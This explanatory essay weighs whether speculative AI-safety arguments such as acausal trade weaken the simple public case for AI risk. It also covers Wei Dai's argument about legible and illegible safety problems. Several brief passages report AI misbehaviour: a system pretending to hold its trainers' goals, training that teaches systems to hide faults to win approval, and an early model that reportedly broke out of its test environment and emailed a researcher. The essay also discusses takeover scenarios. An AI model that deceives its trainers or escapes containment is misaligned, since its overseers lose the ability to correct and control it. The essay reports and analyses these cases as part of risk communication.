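# Whether speculative AI-safety arguments weaken the simple case for AI risk, and how to choose what to tell the public

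## The simple case, the speculative arguments and the question between them

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future. People who take that risk seriously disagree about how to explain it to the public and how much of their more difficult thinking to share.

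Suppose a campaigner has two minutes to explain to a stranger that companies are trying to build machines far more capable than people, that nobody yet knows how to control such machines, and that this may be unsafe. The stranger finds this reasonable, looks up the campaigner's organisation, and comes across an essay by the same people on acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but who reason about each other's decisions. The essay may make no difference, or the stranger may decide that these people are cranks and dismiss the campaigner's explanation too. There is a case for keeping such essays out of sight if that reaction is common, but if it is rare, doing so would do the field some harm and very little good.

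### From private discussion to public argument

For a long time the problem hardly arose, because few outsiders read AI-safety research. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, research on alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values) grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. The researchers who followed built a separate community with its own funders, training programmes and forums, the best known being LessWrong. This isolation was partly deliberate. According to another Transformer article, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, people in the field feared that public attention would set off a race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Their fear turned out to have some basis. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*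 (2014) brought the field's concerns to the public as a New York Times best-seller, and it also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two months earlier, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in building the largest models had drawn more than 1,000 names, but few from the leading companies. The new statement was deliberately kept to 22 words. The Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that its signers did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Such a short statement left out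 the details they might have disputed. Its success is good evidence that experts with incompatible theories could sign the same statement, but not much evidence about what persuades the public.

The audience has since grown well beyond experts. Activists went on hunger strike against AI companies in 2025, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts, and in March 2026 between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched on Anthropic's San Francisco office. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, after decades of treating mass persuasion as a distraction, wrote a book for the general reader and hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at their offices. The same people now write for both specialists and the public, and anyone using a search engine can find either kind of writing. Spillover is the effect that material written for one audience has on another audience that comes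 across it.

### The simple case

The simple case for AI risk starts with large companies trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything of economic or military importance. The companies train these systems instead of programming them line by line, so they cannot specify what the systems will pursue or verify it afterwards. An AI that was much more capable than people and pursued something they did not want could escape human control, which could end in catastrophe.

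Linch (2026) gives almost exactly this version in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, and adds that it does not require the AI to be evil or conscious. *The basic case for doom*, a blog post, has four premises: people will build superintelligent AI, it will act like an agent with long-term goals, nobody will manage to align it, and an unaligned agent of that kind will kill everyone or do something about as bad. According to the post, readers can accept all this without believing that AI systems would trade acausally.

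A shorter version of the simple case, in *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026), uses two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It doesn't make fewer assumptions, because the second premise contains everything that *The basic case for doom* spreads over three. A list of ten arguments for existential risk from AI, by the research project AI Impacts, includes an even thinner argument that AI will have very large impacts, and that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. The list also gives the obvious objection that the world's electricity supply has very large impacts too, yet nobody counts electricity producers as an existential risk.

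*The basic case for doom* attaches numbers to its premises. The probability of the conclusion, by this route, is the product of the four probabilities, each taken on the supposition that the earlier premises hold:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Someone who gives each of the four premises a 50% chance gets 1/16, or about 6%. The blogger's own figures are 50% (for the next decade), 60%, 30% and 70%, which also multiply to about 6%, though the blogger warns against taking them too literally. Commenters disputed several of the premises. One put the chance of superintelligence within the decade below 10%, and another objected that alignment is a matter of degree, like car safety.

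Even the simple case sounds strange to someone hearing it for the first time. *Simpler explanations of AGI risk*, a guide to short conversations with newcomers, notes that the subject "sounds weird and new" to them. In *Meta on the simplest case for AI catastrophe* (2026), Linch complains that introductions make this worse with insider jargon and asides on why the writer disagrees with Yudkowsky. By the time newcomers reach the speculative essay, they have therefore already accepted one strange idea.

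### Simple is not the same as mild

A message can be simple, meaning it has few steps, without being mild, meaning it makes a modest claim. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* is both. It argues that AI will probably change every aspect of life very fast, that fast change is hard to steer when powerful parties want different things, and that the change could therefore go extremely badly for people. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is shorter but makes a claim about as extreme as possible.

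How extreme a message is depends on how bad the outcome is and how confident the speaker is. The 2023 statement named the worst outcome but attached no probability to it, which is presumably one reason so many cautious people could sign. "Everyone dies" combines the worst outcome with certainty. To be 95% sure of catastrophe from an argument with four premises, a person must be nearly 99% sure of each. The simple case is enough for a campaigner who says catastrophe "might" happen, but one who says it "will" happen needs much more argument, some of it contested.

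### What the fuller argument adds

To look for flaws in that further argument, Grace (2022) set it out in three steps in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*.

Grace's first step is that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. Such systems are commercially useful, and training may produce them even if nobody intends it. There are also "coherence arguments" that an agent with inconsistent preferences has reason to make them consistent, so a system with some goal-directedness will tend to acquire more. This step assumes a particular kind of goal-directedness, close to that of a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best serves one fixed ranking of outcomes. Such a system is dangerous because it has a use for almost any resource it can reach. A thermostat also has a goal, but it is harmless. Grace thinks that many useful systems could lie in between, doing a job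 in familiar conditions without looking for new ways to do it.

She also doubts that correcting inconsistencies must make a system's preferences coherent. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices an inconsistency between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences still form a cycle.

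Part of this is now out of date. In 2022, Grace could imagine an economy with demand mostly for systems like the early GPT models, which turn an input into an output and stop. By February 2026, Linch could point to coding agents that carry out whole projects, and to strong commercial and military reasons to build more of them. Companies do want agents, but whether the agents they get resemble maximisers is still an open question.

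The second step is that the goals of these systems will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Hardly anyone thinks training is perfect, but this step requires small errors in those goals to be ruinous. Yudkowsky had argued that they are, since human values without one ingredient, such as boredom, might recommend repeating the same perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do, and AI now learns human values more in the way it learns faces. She allows a serious exception for a system that understands its situation, which might merely pretend to have the goals its trainers want, and whose real goals could then be anything. The step also requires goals that reach far into the future, because a player who cares only about winning the current timed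 chess game has no reason to spend the time gathering power.

The third step is that AI systems with bad goals would be capable of taking control from humans, quickly or gradually. This assumes that intelligence outweighs every other advantage. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in present-day America who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from the society around him. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. A machine somewhat cleverer than one person might therefore be less powerful than a civilisation, though Grace does not rule out that enough such machines together could match one.

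Grace's most awkward objection applies to the whole argument. If "corporation" replaces "AI system" throughout, most of the argument still works, yet few people expect corporations to end the world. If the difference is that corporations consist of humans, or are not clever or coherent enough, the argument needs to include that as a premise. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", and says she does not see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely. That is roughly what the simple case claims, so her objections weaken the confident version of the argument more than the modest one.

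### Which speculative arguments the simple case depends on

A speculative argument about AI rests on a long chain of reasoning or on contested philosophy. Such arguments differ greatly in how much depends on them. The test is to assume that one of them is wrong and check how much this weakens the simple case.

The simple case would be noticeably weaker without instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as gathering resources or preventing interference. *The basic case for doom* uses it to get from an AI with the wrong goals to an AI that kills people, and Linch uses the same idea without naming it. Grace doubts it because control of the universe would help with nearly any aim, including her own hopes of romance, but would take so much effort that no sensible person pursues romance that way. How much easier it would be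 for an AI is an empirical question. Coherence arguments matter less to the simple case, because the commercial demand for agents supports Grace's first step without them. Some routes to disaster on the AI Impacts list need neither argument. For example, events might move too fast for people to make meaningful choices.

Whether AI is conscious is a separate question from whether it poses an existential risk. *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025) argues that people conflate the two because they confuse consciousness with intelligence, and that only intelligence directly predicts the threat. The paper allows that consciousness might still affect the risk incidentally, lowering it by helping with alignment or raising it if certain capabilities require consciousness.

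Acausal trade is further removed from the simple case, and so are simulation arguments, which concern whether the world that people or an AI observe is a computer simulation. These are mostly about what advanced agents would do or believe once they existed, and none of Grace's three steps depends on them. Unlike instrumental convergence, which bears on one of the factors multiplied above, acausal trade bears on none of them.

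An argument's place in this order can't be reliably judged by how odd it sounds. Coherence arguments are dry and technical, but they support a premise of the simple case. The simple case does not need machines to be conscious, even though a century of films has made that idea familiar.

### Four ways one argument can affect another

A bad essay on acausal trade therefore doesn't logically weaken the campaigner's two-minute case for AI risk. Any damage must come through people's reactions, and this can happen in at least four ways.

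Dilution occurs when weaker arguments in a message reduce the force of a strong one. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, made a similar point when he told Roose that pushing a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". He was speaking from experience about policy proposals, though, and weak arguments may have a different effect. Dilution is the easiest effect to avoid, because campaigners can leave acausal trade out of the pitch.

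Leaving out the speculative argument does not protect the speaker's reputation, because the essay that makes it is still online under the same name. Transformer reports that LessWrong has hosted claims such as that AIs might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote that such claims lead some established academics to place the forum's users at the peak of "mount stupid". This is one insider's account of how academics judge a neighbouring field, and members of the public may be more forgiving or may never read the essay.

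Arguments can also compete for attention, even when nobody connects them with the same source. When the environmentalist Bill McKibben signed the 2023 statement, a Fortune reporter asked him about the risk of drawing attention away from the climate cause (*Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, 2023). The writer Anton Leicht has the reverse fear, that a popular movement against AI will adopt everyday grievances and drop extinction. In both examples, the competing issue is large and familiar. An obscure essay on decision theory gets very little of the public's attention, though it could easily be the subject of the one article that a journalist writes about the field that month.

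Finally, publicity affects who joins the field. Many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to enter it. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a typical path, in which a computer science student reads books like *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, and then gets a job building language models. Difficult material may help the cause by attracting people who enjoy hard problems, but it may also keep others away. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, likened academics' wariness of the field to the suspicion people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Both effects take years to show, so a survey taken an hour after people read an essay would miss them.

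## The case for keeping speculative arguments out of public outreach

A person can take acausal trade seriously and still want campaigners not to mention it in public. The simple case for AI risk doesn't depend on acausal trade or machine consciousness, so hearing about them gives a stranger no extra reason to worry about AI and may give them a reason to stop listening. If a speculative argument doesn't help a campaign, even a small risk of ridicule is enough to count against using it.

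### Weirdness as a budget

The best-known version of this advice comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good. In *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely* (2014), Peter Wildeford, who then wrote as Peter Hurford, argued that an audience tolerates only a limited number of strange claims from one speaker. If someone urges friends to give half their income to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, become vegan, sign up for cryonics (the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them) and demand open borders, the friends will probably resist all of it. Wildeford hypothesized that the same person would do much better by pushing only one of these causes.

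Wildeford gave three psychological reasons. People tend to dismiss an idea that sounds absurd despite good evidence for it, and they are less likely to believe something that few others believe. They also let their impression of one trait affect how they judge a person's other traits (the halo effect). This also helps the speaker, because an odd belief seems less odd in someone who is otherwise conventional. Wildeford therefore advised readers to dress normally and to support ordinary policies that are almost as good as the radical ones, such as a better tax credit for low earners instead of a universal basic income.

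The post described its own evidence as not very strong and called for market research. One relevant older idea is "idiosyncrasy credit", which the social psychologist Edwin Hollander introduced in 1958. Members of a group build up this credit by conforming and use it up by deviating. A 1949 study in a Hungarian nursery fits the idea. Older children placed among younger ones led them best if they conformed at first and made small changes later. But Hollander was describing groups whose members know one another. A stranger who finds an essay through a search engine has never seen its author conform, so the author has no credit with that reader at the start.

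Commenters soon objected that the number of points isn't fixed. One preferred to say that speakers can be as strange as they like, but get less attention the stranger they are. Others noted that people can earn more points through fame or good work, or borrow them. Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees, for example, had arguably made Yudkowsky's arguments more appealing by lending them academic prestige. Wildeford accepted these as refinements and replied that the advice was for ordinary advocates, who have no fame to draw on. That seems fair, since a campaigner with two minutes has little time to build credibility before saying something strange.

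Another commenter argued that radicals help moderates by making them look normal, as vegans do for vegetarians. This works when the two positions lie on the same scale. For example, "everyone dies" may well make "this could go badly" sound moderate. But acausal trade isn't a more extreme version of the claim that AI could escape human control, so it seems unlikely to have the same effect.

A later criticism was that "weird" lumps together different judgments. An audience may decide that a speaker is unserious, unrealistic or untrustworthy, and each problem has a different remedy. Wearing a suit helps a speaker seem serious, and proposing a modest policy helps them seem realistic. An essay on acausal trade mainly risks making its writer seem untrustworthy, because readers may conclude that the writer forms beliefs in an abnormal way. Distrust would hurt the simple case most, since people who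 cannot check its technical premises have to take them partly on trust.

Katja Grace questioned the idea of a weirdness budget in *The economy of weirdness* (2015). She pointed out that many unusual traits are divisive, and that whether this is bad depends on how many people one needs to win over. A trait that 90% of people dislike and 10% love is a poor choice for someone who wants everyone to think them basically all right, but it may be a good one for someone who needs a few people to fund an experimental research organisation. Grace also noted that an organisation's interests differ from its members'. Someone who cares about whales and bad haircuts might do best by advocating both, but a whale charity would much rather they talked only about whales. On this view, the case for restraint is strong for a campaign that needs broad support and much weaker for a researcher looking for a few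 collaborators.

The post's history complicates its advice. Wildeford's examples of weird ideas in 2014 included spending more on existential risk and on research into "Friendly AI". The post suggested that effective altruists might leave AI risk to MIRI and not talk about it much at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. The simple case for AI risk was then one of the strange claims thought to endanger more respectable causes. By 2022 Wildeford had come to favour "keeping EA weird", arguing that the movement now had enough credibility and that weirdness had drawn attention to neglected subjects, including AI risk. The original advice may still have been right for its time, but anyone who applies it today has to guess which ideas that now seem weird will seem sensible in ten years.

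### Fewer premises

There is also an argument for restraint that needs no psychology. If an argument has five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. An argument with only two such steps holds with a probability of 64%. A critic needs just one step to fail, and with five steps the odds are two to one that at least one does. Even at 90% a step, the five-step argument comes out at only 59%. An extra step can never make the whole more probable, however plausible it is.

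A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog used this reasoning in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The review divided the route to catastrophe into five stages and estimated the probability of each: people build superintelligence (90%), ordinary training fails to align it (30%), better methods fail too (30%), no near-disaster leads people to shut it down (40%), and it is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%). Multiplying these gives 2.6%. The blogger didn't find this reassuring, and remarked that at those odds a reader is more likely to die from misaligned AI than in a car crash.

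Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the review had committed the "multiple-stage fallacy". Yudkowsky named the fallacy and gave the standard example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. The forecaster Nate Silver listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which implied a less than 2% chance of winning. After Trump had done four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Silver's mistake was to treat the stages as independent. A candidate who has passed the first four is evidently stronger than Silver had believed, and so is more likely to pass the fifth.

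People are also reluctant to call any single step nearly certain, so a list with enough stages can make almost anything look improbable, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out. Harms shows that the same method can make disaster look likely. It sounds cautious to assume that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, but that implies a 63% chance of disaster over the century.

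A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2021 described a catastrophe that happens only if six conditions all hold, with Soares, who thinks any one of several conditions would be enough. Unlike required steps, alternative routes raise the total risk. If three independent routes each have a 20% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 49%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares compared an estimate of 5% with his own rough 77% and concluded that such a wide gap must reflect real disagreement about AI, beyond any error in the multiplication.

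Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge, replying that the review already estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. The blogger added that people can also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities. Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but doubts that the blogger really adjusted the later estimates for each earlier failure.

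For outreach, the calculation favours arguments that claim less, though these aren't always shorter. A speaker who presents acausal trade as a step in the simple case weakens that case. An essay about acausal trade elsewhere on the same website doesn't change the case's probability, unless readers mistake acausal trade for one of the steps.

### The weakest link

An opponent who wants to discredit a case can choose which of the speaker's claims to answer, and the strangest is usually the easiest to mock. Refuting that claim defeats the argument only if it is a premise, and even then the conclusion may have other support. But an audience that can't tell which claims the case depends on may assume the whole case has failed, even if the refuted claim was just something else the speaker believes.

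Even sympathetic readers can lose track of which claim they are disputing. Kendiukhov (2025) complained that many critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on LessWrong confused whether the book's arguments are sound, whether its title is true, and whether governments should adopt its proposal to shut development down. A reader could reject half the arguments and still accept the title. Bentham's Bulldog, for instance, objected that the book relied on an analogy with evolution to explain why an AI would acquire strange goals. Harms answered that the book also gave simple arguments, and that it spent so long on the analogy because uninformed readers benefit most from such aids to intuition. The analogy was included to help beginners, but it gave a critic something to attack.

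Kendiukhov was defending the title's claim and did not say how many critics made the mistake, so the example is weak evidence of how often the public would make it. If campaigners left out acausal trade, opponents would attack the next strangest claim, which might be superintelligence itself. Leaving it out would still help, because campaigners have good answers about superintelligence and those answers are relevant to the case they are trying to make.

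### Why care, and what to do

Even an argument that isn't exotic can be too specific. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* argues that arguments for AI risk often assume far too much, and that this could make people less safe. If the public has learned to watch for one detailed scenario, people may give less scrutiny to a real danger that takes another form.

Specific stories also give sceptics an easy reply. Researchers disagree widely about how AI might cause a catastrophe, and people sometimes cite this as a reason to dismiss the whole subject. The disagreement counts against any one scenario, but not against the general argument that AI will probably transform the world and that steering such a change is important and difficult.

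People can't work out what to do from a general argument alone. For example, they need to know that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth, not just that human activity is disrupting the climate, to see that emitting less of those gases would help. Some people in the field therefore propose that newcomers first hear the most general and robust reasons to care about AI, and only afterwards consider particular threats and what to do about them.

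Critics of the proposal see a risk of bait and switch. In a hypothetical case, Alice, a safety researcher, persuades Bob that AI will have an enormous effect on the world. Bob concludes that armies shouldn't use it. Alice then sets him to work on training AI systems from human feedback, which has little to do with what convinced him. Defenders reply that the general argument should lead Bob to investigate what is likely to go wrong. That might suit someone choosing a career, but a campaign that asks voters to support a particular law has to give them reasons for that law.

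Speculation also tends to return when the question becomes what to do about the danger. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* assumes as little as possible about the danger itself, then recommends peace, the rule of law and a deep understanding of the technology. It also suggests that AI systems should be able to make mutually beneficial trade agreements with people and, "very speculatively", that humanity may need many AIs wiser than itself to get through the transition. A campaigner could leave out those last two suggestions without weakening the reasons to care about AI risk.

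### What 17 experts thought had gone wrong

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a set of interviews that the nonprofit FAR AI funded and published, offers some evidence that insiders share these worries. Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean asked 17 AI safety experts a standard list of questions, leaving room for discussion and sometimes changing the wording. The last question was whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. McLean chose people for their variety of opinion and background, their seniority and how easily he could reach them. He approached several people at MIRI, but none was available.

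Nine of the 17 people cited an overreliance on theoretical argument, eight cited insularity and six cited poor communication. Four thought some people pushed views that were too extreme or weird, and two complained of jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

Each figure counts the people who thought of a complaint and found it important enough to mention, not everyone who agrees with it. The question was open, and not every subject came up in every interview, so the eight people who did not mention theory may agree with the nine who did, or may never have considered it. One person could raise several complaints. Everyone McLean asked already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so their views on what puts outsiders off are informed guesses.

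The details only partly support the case for restraint. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said that people underestimate the "conjunctive burden" of long, abstract arguments, which is the multiplication problem again. Jamie Bernardi, who co-founded the training organisation BlueDot Impact, said that early writers had imagined an agent reasoning its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas the leading systems of the day got their abilities from vast amounts of training data. This is a good example of an over-specific story going out of date. But both were criticising how the field reasons, and would presumably have the same complaint even if the public never read the arguments.

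The complaints about extreme or weird views mostly concerned tone and confidence. The examples McLean reports include Yudkowsky's certainty of disaster, protests by the campaign group PauseAI, and the organisation Conjecture's opposition to safety policies it considered too weak. None involves acausal trade or machine consciousness. The interviews are therefore better evidence that some experts want milder messages than that they want to hide speculative arguments.

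David Krueger wanted blunter messages and thought the field was too afraid of sensational phrases such as "AI might take over", which get attention and state the concern clearly. This is consistent with his warning that strange claims on LessWrong put academics off, because "AI might take over" is alarming but needs no contested philosophy. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, defended MIRI's early theoretical research. He said that when much of it was done, researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. By 2024 he thought the best work was all empirical.

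A commenter on *Big Picture AI Safety* noted that its list of mistakes seems to come from two camps criticizing each other. One camp wants the field to be less theoretical, insular and extreme, and to stop advocating a pause. The other wants it to be more independent of the leading AI companies and to pay more attention to policy. Another commenter thought the sample leaned towards people close to those companies and to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, who tend to be more optimistic than people at MIRI. If so, part of what looks like expert advice about communication is one faction's opinion of its rivals, and a different sample of 17 people could have produced quite different totals.

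### Where restraint would have to stop

A campaign can easily leave acausal trade out of a leaflet, but it is much harder to keep the leaflet's readers from finding the idea elsewhere. One commenter on Wildeford's post suggested that the heads of major organisations limit how many strange ideas they voice, while researchers voice more than the public will readily accept and allies soften the researchers' claims afterwards. This works only as long as the public mostly hears from the allies. On the open web, a reader can get from a campaign's home page to a researcher's strangest essay in a few clicks, and a hostile journalist has good reason to look for it.

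Researchers could make such essays less conspicuous by using technical language or posting them in obscure places. Fewer people would then find them by accident, but this would add to the jargon and insularity that McLean's interviewees complained about, and it wouldn't stop someone looking for embarrassing material. An author who wants to be sure that outsiders never see an essay has to keep it private.

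Keeping speculative arguments private has drawbacks even for people who care only about the simple case. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy, told McLean that some researchers, including those at MIRI, had been too secretive. McLean explains in the summary that work few people see gets little correction, so secrecy is itself a sign of poor quality. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, counted the field's secrecy among the habits that make outsiders suspect it of seeking power, and recommended openness as a way to earn legitimacy. Readers who discover that a group has hidden its odder beliefs may trust it less than if it had stated them openly.

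Leaving speculative arguments unpublished would also have the greatest effect on what the writer Wei Dai calls illegible problems, the safety problems that decision-makers cannot readily understand. If some of those problems are real, decision-makers would not hear of them until someone found a simple way to explain them, and fewer people would be looking for one.

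## The case for publicising the difficult arguments

Wei Dai thinks people in AI safety should put much more effort into explaining the problems that outsiders find hardest to follow. Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) concerns when companies release powerful AI and which problems remain unsolved then, and has little to do with winning sympathy for the field.

### Why solving a problem might do harm

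Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and government policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while the problem looks unsolved. If a problem is illegible, because it is hard to understand or lies in a common blind spot, they may well go ahead without a solution. Dai treats this as a sharp division for simplicity, though it is a matter of degree.

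The argument assumes that leaders will delay releasing an AI while a problem they understand (a "legible" problem) remains unsolved. Solving that problem removes a reason to wait, so the AI is released sooner. That leaves less time to solve the problems leaders don't understand ("illegible" problems), and the AI is more likely to be released with those unsolved. Work on legible problems may therefore do little good or even some harm, much as work on making AI more capable might. But if someone explains an illegible problem well enough, leaders will wait for a solution to that one too. Dai concludes that making such a problem legible is almost as good as solving it. It may also be more useful than working on the problem directly, because companies are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise.

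Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the AI will be safe only if researchers have solved two problems, one understood and one obscure, and the chance that they have solved the obscure one rises by 4 percentage points a year. At the normal pace they solve the understood problem in year 10, and leaders wait until then. The chance that they have also solved the obscure problem is

10 × 4% = 40%

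With extra work they solve the understood problem in year 5, and leaders release the AI at once. The chance is now

5 × 4% = 20%

The extra work has halved the chance of a good outcome. If someone had instead made leaders understand the obscure problem, the leaders would have waited for a solution to it as well.

Now suppose leaders don't wait, because competition makes them release the AI in year 5 whatever happens. The chance of having solved the obscure problem by then is 20% with or without the extra work, so the extra work no longer causes a loss. It helps, because without it the AI would be released with the understood problem unsolved too.

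Nobody knows whether leaders would wait. If the probability that they would is q, the chance of a good outcome is 0.4q without the extra work and 0.2 with it, so the work does harm only if q is above 50%. That threshold is lower for less dangerous problems. If leaving the understood problem unsolved would cause disaster only one time in ten, the work does harm once q passes about 9%. Dai's argument is therefore strongest for problems that worry companies enough to delay a release but wouldn't do much damage. This describes one of Dai's examples of a very legible problem, "wokeness" in the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, but not another, a chatbot that helps terrorists make biological weapons.

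The example also assumes that work on one problem doesn't help with the other. But according to Dai, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that making present-day models behave could teach researchers what they need for the harder problem of aligning much more capable ones. If the extra work doubled progress on the obscure problem to 8 points a year, five years would still give 40%. Dai responds by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

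### What the obscure problems are

Dai's first post gave no examples, and many readers asked for some, so *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists them. Some of the problems are plainly philosophical, such as how an agent should make decisions, what morality is, and how people make progress in philosophy. Some are weaknesses in proposed solutions such as corrigibility, which means building an AI that lets people correct it. Others concern strategy. For example, AI systems that coordinate extremely well could concentrate power by making very large organisations more efficient.

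One item on the list can be explained without philosophy. Engineers know that an AI that behaves well in familiar conditions may behave badly in unfamiliar ones, and Dai thinks the same is true of people. For example, a decent shopkeeper with an AI that does exactly as it is told might come to rule a space colony or a vast virtual world, where nobody can object. Such power might corrupt the shopkeeper or reveal what they had been like all along. This could happen even if we solved the problem at the centre of the simple case, which is keeping AI under human control.

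Other items, such as the possibility of influencing universes vastly larger than our own, would be much harder to explain to a stranger. Dai feels some hopelessness about making the whole list clear to the people who matter and suggests, as a fallback, convincing leaders that there are probably important problems they cannot see. They would then know that it is risky to release an AI just because every problem they can see looks solved. A campaigner could say this in a sentence, but people could give the same warning about any new technology, so leaders would probably want at least one example.

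Dai also criticises MIRI for concentrating on a single danger, a takeover by misaligned AI. If a company announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no further reason to hold AI back, even though many other problems remained. The objection also applies to any campaign that uses only the simple case, because the central claim of that case is that nobody knows how to control advanced AI, and a company could one day say, rightly or wrongly, that it does.

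### Whether leaders wait

Several readers doubted that leaders would halt AI development just because they understood a problem with it. One used the term "halt assumption" for the belief that they would, and noted that nobody in charge is halting development now, even though alignment is unsolved. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler".

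Another reader applied the doubt to the case that had prompted Dai's post. Dai had often said that more philosophers should work on AI safety, but felt bad, without knowing why, when he heard that Joseph Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. The reader replied that Anthropic was unlikely to delay a model because the document describing how it should behave was mediocre, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as fast.

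Research on races gives Dai some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and a disaster would hurt both. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. If real companies behaved like this, convincing their leaders that a risk was high could slow them down. In the model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do.

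Experimental evidence is less encouraging. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in three versions of a game, which differed in the maximum risk to the player. The main finding was that falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. People in a game have less to lose than the head of a company, but if the result carries over, the company heads least likely to wait are those who are behind. Their decision to go ahead would put pressure on everyone else.

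Leaders do sometimes delay releasing a model. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its latest model too dangerous to release, as Kai Williams reported in an article reprinted by Fred Talks (2026). The safety problem was unusually legible, because an early version had broken out of its restricted test environment and emailed the safety researcher Sam Bowman.

Dai responds to such doubts by narrowing the argument to problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment", meaning those that would delay a release. This fixes the logic but leaves open how many problems qualify. Work on a serious problem that companies would ignore anyway is still worth doing.

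In the comments on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a more pessimistic reader thought it pointless to explain problems to companies if understanding them would lose the companies money. A leader who became worried enough to slow down would come under pressure from investors and might be replaced, or the company might be overtaken by a competitor. The reader wanted to spread power over AI more widely. Dai replied that this would make almost every problem on the list worse, and that safety would require overriding markets through regulation and international agreements. If safety does require such rules, persuading company leaders isn't enough, because officials and voters would have to support them.

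### Objections to the problems themselves

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was suspicious of the argument's form, which is that nobody should make an improvement because people will react badly to it. He noted, without necessarily endorsing either, that the standard reply to such arguments is that "good things are good" and that a more sophisticated one is to fix the bad reaction. Dai pointed out that the first reply would also excuse work on making AI more capable, since a safe and capable AI would be a good thing. Wentworth answered that such work directly builds something dangerous, whatever other people decide. Dai was not convinced, arguing that even a dangerous AI does harm only if someone releases it too early or fails to secure it.

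Wentworth had a different worry, that people often solve legible problems in ways that make the illegible ones worse. His main example was training AI on human feedback. He didn't explain why this happens, but one plausible reason is that a system can earn approval by hiding its faults as well as by correcting them. This worry doesn't depend on leaders waiting, so the halt objection doesn't apply to it.

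Some obscure problems may also be neglected for good reason. One reader suggested that the clearest problems tend to be the most important, in which case Dai's advice would divert scarce researchers from urgent work to "fruitless navel-gazing". If people have tried for years to describe how a problem could lead to catastrophe and failed, it probably won't lead to one. The reader called such problems "terminally illegible" and proposed that researchers record how long they had spent trying, so that others would know when to give up.

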